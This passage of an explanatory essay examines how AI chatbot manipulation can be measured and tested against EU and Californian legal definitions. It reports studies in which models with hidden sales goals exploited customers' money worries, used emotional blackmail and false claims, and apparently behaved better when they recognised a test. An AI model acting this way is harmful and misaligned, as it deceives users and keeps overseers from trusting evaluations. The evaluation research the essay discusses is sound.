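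The comparison between the two AI groups is the most informative part of the study because only the instructions differed. The comparison with the cards is much harder to interpret, since a chatbot answers questions, adapts to objections and holds people's attention in a way that six cards can't. A participant who moved her money because the chat helped her understand the two funds better counted the same as one who moved it because Gemini had frightened her. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes both kinds of influence.

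The study would have separated these effects if it had included a group that talked to an AI arguing openly and honestly for the same side. The group whose chatbot had only a hidden goal comes closest, but the chatbot concealed that goal and still used some manipulative techniques. The cards were also more persuasive in health, where they were made to look like reviews from a focus group. They changed the minds of 46% of opponents there, compared with about a third in the other subjects, so Gemini's poor result in health may partly reflect the stronger cards.

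Participants' impressions of the chatbot did little to reveal manipulation. In the policy experiments, they rated its helpfulness at 4.25 out of 5 without instructions to manipulate and 4.24 with them. Their ratings of its balance fell only from 3.7 to 3.5.

Google had already published some of these results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model's abilities and risks, but the counts of manipulative techniques came later. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the work as simulated misuse, so the results mostly concern what the model can do for someone with bad intentions. In separate conversations where Gemini only had to help simulated users decide, 1.9% of its replies contained one of the techniques. The experiments did not cover companionship, where a chatbot might plead with a user not to leave.

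### Looking for dark patterns in transcripts

Counting techniques in transcripts is far cheaper than recruiting 10,000 people. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built an early benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for dark patterns in chatbots. They wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the results, which gave them 660 prompts in six categories:

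- favouring the developer's own products
- cultivating a false friendship to retain the user
- flattering the user's existing opinions
- posing as a person
- producing harmful content
- changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it

Fourteen models each gave one reply to every prompt. Three of these models then judged whether each reply contained the pattern. On average, 48% of replies did, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The scores are now out of date because they cover models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

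The design has the same limits whichever model is tested. The prompts are written to provoke dark patterns, so 48% is not the rate in ordinary use. The harmful content category includes writing a misleading story that the user asked for, which doesn't manipulate the user. The retention category comes closest to a companion chatbot's plea to stay, but each test stops after one reply, so it can't measure what happens when somebody tries to leave after a year of conversations.

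A more recent test, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used four-turn conversations. GPT-4o played a user with particular weaknesses, the model under test gave advice, and a version of GPT-4o scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Across 1,000 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, so manipulation does not simply rise with ability. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence appeared mainly in the later turns, which a test of single replies would miss.

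Some of those points probably reflect caution. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and dependence fell, but its scores for obfuscation and "tactical deception" rose. They suggest the model was choosing its words more carefully. A total score that counts hedging as manipulation is hard to use for comparing models.

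Tests with simulated users can also give different results from tests with real people. When told to manipulate in DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, about twice the rate with real people. The gap may have two causes. The researchers think simulated and real users behave differently in conversation. The researchers could also give the model harsher instructions when no real person would read its replies.

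### A hidden goal and a customer short of money

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a clearer comparison. In one example, an airline offers a customer a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first ask a model many times which option it recommends. If it clearly prefers the refund, they add a line to its hidden instructions telling it to promote the voucher. They then send it two messages that are identical except that the customer says money is extremely tight in one and not an issue in the other. If the model's replies to the first message use her finances more as a reason to take the voucher, the difference is a response to her weakness.

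The test covered 15 models in 540 invented scenarios and collected 619,600 replies. Fourteen models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 exploited a customer's distress or money worries to do it. In nine openly available models, the hidden goal increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the matched customers. For the newest Gemini model tested, the difference was 21.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the goal, and GPT-5.4-mini advised one customer with little money against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

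This is good evidence that a business can get most current models to exploit what customers tell the models. It doesn't show how many customers would give in, because no real customers took part. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with human participants by Sabour and colleagues. When advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, the odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

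*AI Watchdog* (2026) measures technique and effect in the same conversation. Participants plan a trip or research a work presentation with a chatbot over 13 to 15 turns, and the chatbot has five planned opportunities to use a dark pattern. After each one, the participant makes a choice that shows whether the pattern worked. Because the chatbot writes its replies live, the researchers have to check that the planned pattern appeared.

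### Can the judges recognise manipulation?

All these counts depend on a person or an AI model judging which replies are manipulative. DeepMind's AI judge was 95% accurate against human labels on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. The human standard was itself unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.15 with the AI judge and slightly below 0 with laypeople.

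Some techniques are easier to spot than others. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers labelled 24 outputs from creative work with chatbots. Their agreement score, corrected for chance, was 0.63 for tone policing but 0.11 for sycophancy, or flattering agreement. The second score is misleadingly low because they marked nearly every output as sycophantic, so a lot of agreement would be expected by chance. Even so, a test that finds sycophancy in nearly every output can't distinguish between models.

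Jiang and colleagues asked several AI models, without training them for the task, whether a sales pitch exploited the customer's situation. The best models were right about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79% from the pitch alone and 83% when they could also read the customer's message. Two other AI models produced the labels, though human annotators mostly agreed with them.

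The tests also differ in what they look for. DeepMind counts eight techniques, DarkBench has six categories, CogManip has 15 strategies, and *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) sorts 401 examples into seven kinds of harm. Even if two benchmarks gave similar results, they might not be measuring the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks on various subjects and found that using the same AI judge predicted similar results better than aiming to measure the same concept.

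### Why a persuasion score is not a manipulation score

The largest experiments with people measure persuasion, which includes honest argument. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run two sets of them. In the first set, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They compared participants' level of agreement after the conversation to that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

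Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. However, telling models to use facts and evidence also made their claims less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

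The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. Telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

The second set compared AI with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited one about 12, which suggests that its advantage came from the number of claims it made.

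A persuasion score doesn't show whether a model changed minds with accurate claims or false ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A model that constantly uses manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips, can also get a low score if they don't work. Checking the model's claims would reveal some deception but would miss emotional pressure and one-sided selections of true facts.

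The choice of outcome to measure also matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, according to the write-up of the later experiments. In one of those later experiments, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Some donors may have given more because they learned what the charity does with the money, so the result shows influence but does not show that it was manipulative.

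Most effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to give. A test that stops at the end of a conversation therefore provides little evidence about lasting harm, although a single donation or a bad investment requires only brief influence.

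### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also a poor guide to a model's ordinary behavior if it acts better when it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on openly available reasoning models, such changes had at most small effects on the answers. In a third, the effects differed in size and direction between models.

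This evidence concerns safety tests in general, so it is unclear how much it applies to manipulation. Prompts that openly try to provoke a dark pattern are probably easier to recognise as tests than a conversation with a live person planning a trip. Good results are also harder to interpret if a model may have recognised the test. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, which could mean that it won't exploit customers, or that the invented company and the question's two neat options led it to recognise the test.

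## Can a legal definition be turned into an AI evaluation?

A tester can count manipulative techniques and measure their effects, but most legal definitions also contain words such as "appreciably", which can't be tested until someone assigns them a number. Turning a law into a test can also change what the law forbids. In *AgenticEval* (2025), a system for automated safety testing, an AI judge applies a rule drawn from Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The rule forbids techniques "intentionally designed to manipulate users' decisions or behaviors", especially if they appreciably impair people's choices and could cause significant harm.

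The Act also covers techniques that distort behaviour even if nobody designed them to. The rule leaves these out, so a chatbot could pass this test and still break the law. But the Act makes impairment and significant harm conditions of the ban, whereas "especially if" makes them only aggravating factors, so a chatbot could also fail the test without breaking the law.

### Measuring the elements

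A better way to turn a legal ban into an evaluation is to separate the ban into its elements and work out what a tester could observe for each. Testers can mostly determine whether a case falls within a law's scope without an experiment, except where the law protects people with a particular vulnerability.

| Legal element | Measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Raters or an AI judge mark manipulative techniques in transcripts | Raters disagree about difficult cases |
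| Awareness | Users report what the chatbot wanted and how it tried to get it | People misjudge what influenced them |
| Intent | Instructions, training objective, and behaviour under different incentives | Habits from training may persist when the incentive changes |
| Effect | Randomised comparison of people's choices | The result depends on the comparison group |
| Harm | Small losses in an experiment, or company records | Small losses may not predict large ones |
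| Vulnerability | Separate effects for groups such as lonely users | Small groups need extra recruitment |

Technique can be hard to identify, even though it looks like the easiest element to test because the evidence is in the reply itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that when Google DeepMind tested its AI judge on difficult replies, human raters disagreed with about 30% of the judge's flags. A company facing a fine would dispute those cases. A regulator could count only the techniques on which independent raters agree, but would then miss subtle ones.

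Checking facts doesn't solve this problem, since an answer can be accurate and still mislead. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that such answers are highly likely to escape the AI Act's ban. That may be too pessimistic. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that, under consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice has treated accurate information as potentially misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. Either way, testers need to check what a chatbot left out as well as whether its claims are true.

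Using the broad definition of a subliminal technique, Franklin and colleagues propose checking separately whether the person was aware of the attempt to influence her, of how the technique works and of its effects. If she was unaware of any of these, the tester asks whether the technique significantly reduced her capacity to act on her own values, and then assesses the risk of harm. The tester has to question her after she makes her decision, because earlier questions would put her on her guard.

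People's answers are a weak guide to how much a chatbot manipulated them. In DeepMind's finance experiments, participants rated whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. They gave it 3.80 out of 5 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.82 when it also had instructions to manipulate them. Many people evidently missed the hidden goal, and the ratings were nearly the same even though the chatbot was more manipulative in the second case.

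For open pressure, it may work better to ask a plainer question, such as how free people felt to refuse. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) examines how well dark patterns work on consumers. In an experiment that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy agency, participants were offered a data protection and identity theft plan and later rated how free they had felt to refuse it. That question would suit the companion chatbot's plea about lonely evenings, which the subscriber noticed but may have found hard to resist.

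A more basic objection concerns intent. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that the word "purposefully" in the AI Act "imports mens rea into a statistical process". Mens rea is the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires, and software has no obvious equivalent. A tester can avoid deciding whether a model has intent by examining the company's instructions to the model, what its developers rewarded in training, and whether its behaviour changes with its incentives.

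Suppose the companion chatbot pleads with 40% of departing users when its instructions reward keeping them, and with 5% when they don't. These numbers are invented, but a gap like that would show that the pleading serves the goal of keeping users, and the tester wouldn't need to know what happens inside the model. If the rate were 40% in both cases, the chatbot might have learned to plead in training. To check, the tester would need the training records, or a second model trained without the reward, which could be very expensive.

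Harm is the hardest element to test directly, because researchers cannot ethically persuade a volunteer to lose her savings to see whether the loss is "significant". The DeepMind researchers therefore kept the stakes small and debriefed participants with a video and a compulsory quiz. They also argue that a small harm to individuals may signal a large one to society. But people who risk a £1 bonus on a chatbot's advice might be much more careful with their pensions.

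Company records can be better evidence than a new study. If the companion company chose its farewells by testing them on randomly chosen customers, it has already run the experiment on people spending their own money. An investigator should ask for those results before paying for a new study.

Finally, an average can hide what happens to vulnerable people. If a chatbot raises unwanted renewals by 30 percentage points among the loneliest tenth of users and by 10 points among everyone else, the average rise is only 12. Strahilevitz reported a difference of this kind, with less educated Americans more vulnerable to dark patterns. To measure the effect on lonely users, testers would have to deliberately recruit enough of them.

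### A trial with three groups

Imagine that a regulator wants to know whether the companion chatbot manipulates people into keeping their subscriptions. It recruits adults who have used the app for a month and gives each of them $20, the price of another month. Those who privately say they want to cancel then try to do so, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to one of three groups:

- **Neutral information:** a plain page gives the price, explains what happens to saved conversations, and offers equal buttons for staying and leaving.
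- **Rational persuasion:** the app's model openly argues for staying, but may use only true and relevant reasons.
- **As deployed:** the same model uses the company's own instructions and interface.

The researchers count how many people in each group end up paying for another month. They refund the money afterwards and explain the experiment.

Paying may not be a harmful choice, since somebody might change her mind for a good reason, such as learning that the app has a feature she wants. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) found no consistent definition in the research on dark patterns, and proposed basing measurements on an explicit view of what makes a design wrong. Here the wrong would be that people lose money on something they had said they did not want. A test for wasted time or damaged friendships would need to measure a different outcome.

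Suppose the trial produces these results, which are invented:

| Group | People who pay for an unwanted month |
|---|---|
| Neutral information | 14% |
| Rational persuasion | 20% |
| As deployed | 32% |

The deployed chatbot raises the rate of unwanted payments by 18 percentage points compared with the neutral page. When the model gives only honest reasons, the rate rises by 6 points, so the remaining 12 are the ones that matter for a ban on manipulation. Without the honest-reasons group, the regulator would blame the company for all 18 points, including the customers it had persuaded fairly.

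Even the 12 points may not all come from manipulation. The deployed chatbot might write longer messages or make more claims, so the researchers should match message length and number of claims between the two chatbot groups. Raters should also read the transcripts from the middle group, because DeepMind's model sometimes used manipulative techniques even when told not to deceive people.

A short quiz about what happens to saved conversations would help explain the result. If fewer people in the deployed group know the truth afterwards, the chatbot's false claim probably contributed to the result. If both chatbot groups know the facts equally well, the plea is a more likely cause. A fourth group whose chatbot omits only the plea could test that.

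### What 12 points can prove

Nobody can observe what a person in the deployed group would have done with the honest chatbot, but randomisation makes it possible to estimate this for the group as a whole. Because people are assigned at random, large groups should contain about the same proportion of lonely people, impulsive people and people who were about to change their minds anyway. The 20% in the middle group is therefore a fair estimate of what the deployed group would have done with the honest chatbot.

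That reasoning fails if different kinds of people drop out of each group. In the experiment that Strahilevitz presented, 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people who faced mild dark patterns and 42% of those who faced aggressive ones. Some participants dropped out, perhaps because the aggressive screens annoyed them. Counting dropouts as refusals lowered the acceptance rate for the aggressive group to 37%.

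If the invented trial had 1,000 people in each group, 320 would pay after meeting the deployed chatbot and 200 after meeting the honest one. At least 120 of the 320 payments would then be due to the deployed chatbot's extra influence. If p1 is the rate in the deployed group and p0 the rate in the comparison group, the minimum share of payments due to the treatment is:

(p1 − p0) / p1 = (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.32 = 37.5%

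This figure is a minimum because the deployed chatbot may also have driven some people away. Suppose the pleading put off 50 of the 200 people who would have paid after an honest conversation, and they left. To reach 320 payments, the chatbot must then have won over 170 others, who account for 53% of the total.

The same formula works on real results, such as Strahilevitz's figures with dropouts counted as refusals. At least 70% of the people who accepted the plan under aggressive dark patterns would otherwise have refused it. Under mild dark patterns, 25% of people accepted the plan, and at least 56% of them would otherwise have refused it.

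None of this identifies individual victims. In the invented trial, up to 200 of the 320 people who paid might have done so anyway, and the results don't show which ones. A subscriber who sued would have trouble if the court asked whether the chatbot's manipulation more likely than not caused her loss. Even if she resembles the participants, the trial shows only that the probability is at least 37.5%. A minimum of 70% would make her case much stronger.

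A regulator has less need to find individual victims, because a difference between randomised groups is good evidence that a technique can distort behaviour. The regulator could also base a penalty on the minimum number of extra payments. In the example, that would be 120 payments of $20, or $2,400 for every 1,000 people who tried to leave.

### How much is "appreciable"?

Neither Article 5(1)(a) nor the Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold for "appreciably", so a test's result depends partly on how many people the tester can afford to recruit.

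Researchers usually choose the size of a trial by two conventions. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of people needed in each group is then about:

7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The difference is squared in the denominator, so small effects require very large trials. These are the sizes needed if 20% of the comparison group make the harmful choice:

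| Rise to detect | People per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points, to 32% | About 206 | About 620 |
| 10 points, to 30% | About 290 | About 870 |
| 5 points, to 25% | About 1,090 | About 3,270 |
| 2 points, to 22% | About 6,500 | About 19,500 |

Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of harmful choices by 2 percentage points. A company that tests 206 people per group will probably find no significant difference and announce that its product is safe, while a regulator that tests 6,500 per group will probably find one and conclude that the product is manipulative. Both have followed accepted statistical practice, and the word "appreciably" doesn't determine which of them is right.

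If the legal limit were a rise of 5 points, both could work to the same standard. The company should have to show that the effect is probably below 5 points, a stricter requirement than failing to find an effect. With 206 people per group, an observed rise of 12 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 points, so the true effect could be above or below the limit. Even for a completely harmless chatbot, the company would need about 1,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

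Choosing the limit is a political decision. If 10 million people try to cancel in a month, even a rise of 2 percentage points means 200,000 unwanted payments worth $4 million. The limit could therefore be lower for products with more users. A stricter limit also costs more to test. At an assumed $10 per participant, detecting a 12-point rise costs about $6,200 and detecting a 2-point rise costs about $195,000, excluding researchers' pay.

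The EU's AI Office has considered a version of this trade-off. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), the office co-wrote a paper on how AI evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden. A large developer could easily run the bigger trial, but it might be too much for a start-up with 5,000 users.

European courts may resist any fixed percentage because the average-consumer test in consumer law is not statistical. Judges can therefore protect people whom a statistical cut-off would miss.

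But the Commission's guidelines advise authorities to use behavioural evidence, and they cite a 2024 judgment accepting that biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. A numerical threshold could fit this approach if it only created a presumption. The company would then have to explain a rise of more than 5 points, but a court could still find manipulation below that level.

### Five wordings, graded

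The grades below rate only how testable each definition is. A testable definition may still make a bad law, because it may leave out the manipulation that matters most. An A means that an inspector can tell from transcripts and records whether an AI system's conduct meets the definition. A B means that a randomised trial can settle this once someone sets a numerical threshold. A C means that a trial can settle only some elements of the definition. A D means that the tester must first supply much of the definition.

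| Wording | Grade | What a tester could do | What the wording misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist item: false claims that an offer is about to end | A | Compare the chatbot's claims with the real terms | Every other technique |
| California's privacy definition of a dark pattern | B | Compare the company's consent screen with one that has equal options | Pressure outside consent and privacy requests, as the law mostly uses it |
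| Digital Fairness Act, proposed Article 10 | B | Run the three-group trial on purchases, renewals or continued use | Influence on people who are not acting as consumers |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | C | Measure technique and effect, but estimate significant harm from proxies | Losses too small to be significant |
| EU Code of Practice on harmful manipulation | D | Measure persuasion and deception, then estimate effects on a population | Modest harm to individuals |

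The blacklist item gets the highest grade because testing it doesn't require knowing what the user would otherwise have done. An inspector could hold 1,000 conversations with a shopping chatbot, record every claim about a deadline, and check whether the offer ended then. One false deadline would show a violation. If there were none, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of trials. That could still mean up to 30,000 false claims in 10 million conversations, so even an easy test can't prove that a chatbot never breaks the rule.

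Like "appreciably", the "substantial effect" in California's definition needs a numerical threshold before it can be tested. But the state's symmetry rule largely sets the baseline for judging a company's screen. No comparable rule sets a baseline for a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act suits a trial because it also covers interfaces likely to "otherwise materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour, as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A trial could show such distortion without settling what "manipulate" means. But it would still need the honest comparison group, or successful rational persuasion might count as distortion too.

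The Commission's proposed power to extend the blacklist would also let it combine the blacklist with trials. If trials repeatedly showed that a certain kind of farewell distorts people's decisions, the Commission could ban that farewell by name. Inspectors could then look for it in transcripts without repeating the expensive trials for every company.

The AI Act's ban gets a C mainly because it requires significant harm. The three-group trial can produce strong evidence of a technique and its effect, but losing $20 of study money is not significant harm. Investigators would have to add evidence of harm from complaints, medical records or the company's own data.

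The Code's definition is the hardest to test because it does not define "distortion". A developer could measure how much a model changes people's opinions in a laboratory and multiply that effect by the number of people a propagandist might reach. The result would depend heavily on the number reached, which nobody knows before release.

### Who would write the test, and who would game it?

Regulators have begun to pay for tests of manipulation. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sought contractors to help the AI Office assess risks from general-purpose models. The work is worth €9.08 million in total, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*, and one of its six parts concerns harmful manipulation. Contractors are to develop scenarios, thresholds and evaluation tools. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that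 FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety research group, will do adversarial testing for the manipulation part as a subcontractor.

The thresholds may be the most useful result of this work, since they could provide the number that the Code lacks. But they would concern risks from models across the EU, so they might not help much in judging one company's cancellation page. The usability tests planned in the failed 2023 DETOUR Act would have given the United States a public standard, but not one for chatbots that change what people want.

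Companies may try to game any fixed test. If they know that an AI judge checks for guilt, fear and six other techniques, they can train their chatbots to avoid the obvious phrases and apply pressure in other ways. A company that runs its own trial can also make the honest chatbot used for comparison as persuasive as possible, which shrinks the gap between it and the deployed product. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

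The AI Office wants tools that are "private to the Commission", which would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests. *AgenticEval* instead changes the test after each round. An AI agent compares the questions a model passed with those it failed, then devises a harder way to test it. But a score from March may not be comparable with one from June, because the model has faced different questions.

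Secret or changing tests also conflict with the basic legal principle that people should be able to know what is forbidden before anyone punishes them. A regulator could publish the threshold, the comparison group and the general method while keeping the scenarios secret. The company would know that its chatbot may not raise unwanted renewals by more than 5 points over honest persuasion, but not which customers the testers will recruit or what they will say.

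Measuring people's choices is harder to game than counting phrases. A company can teach a chatbot to avoid the word "lonely", but if the new wording still leads people to pay for a month they don't want, the difference will appear in the trial. Testers should run the trial on the product customers actually use, without warning the company, because a version the company supplies for testing may behave better. Franklin and colleagues would count changing behaviour in response to monitoring as deception if the change is meant to harmfully distort users' understanding or choices. A regulator would have to compare the test conversations with a sample of real ones to detect such a change.
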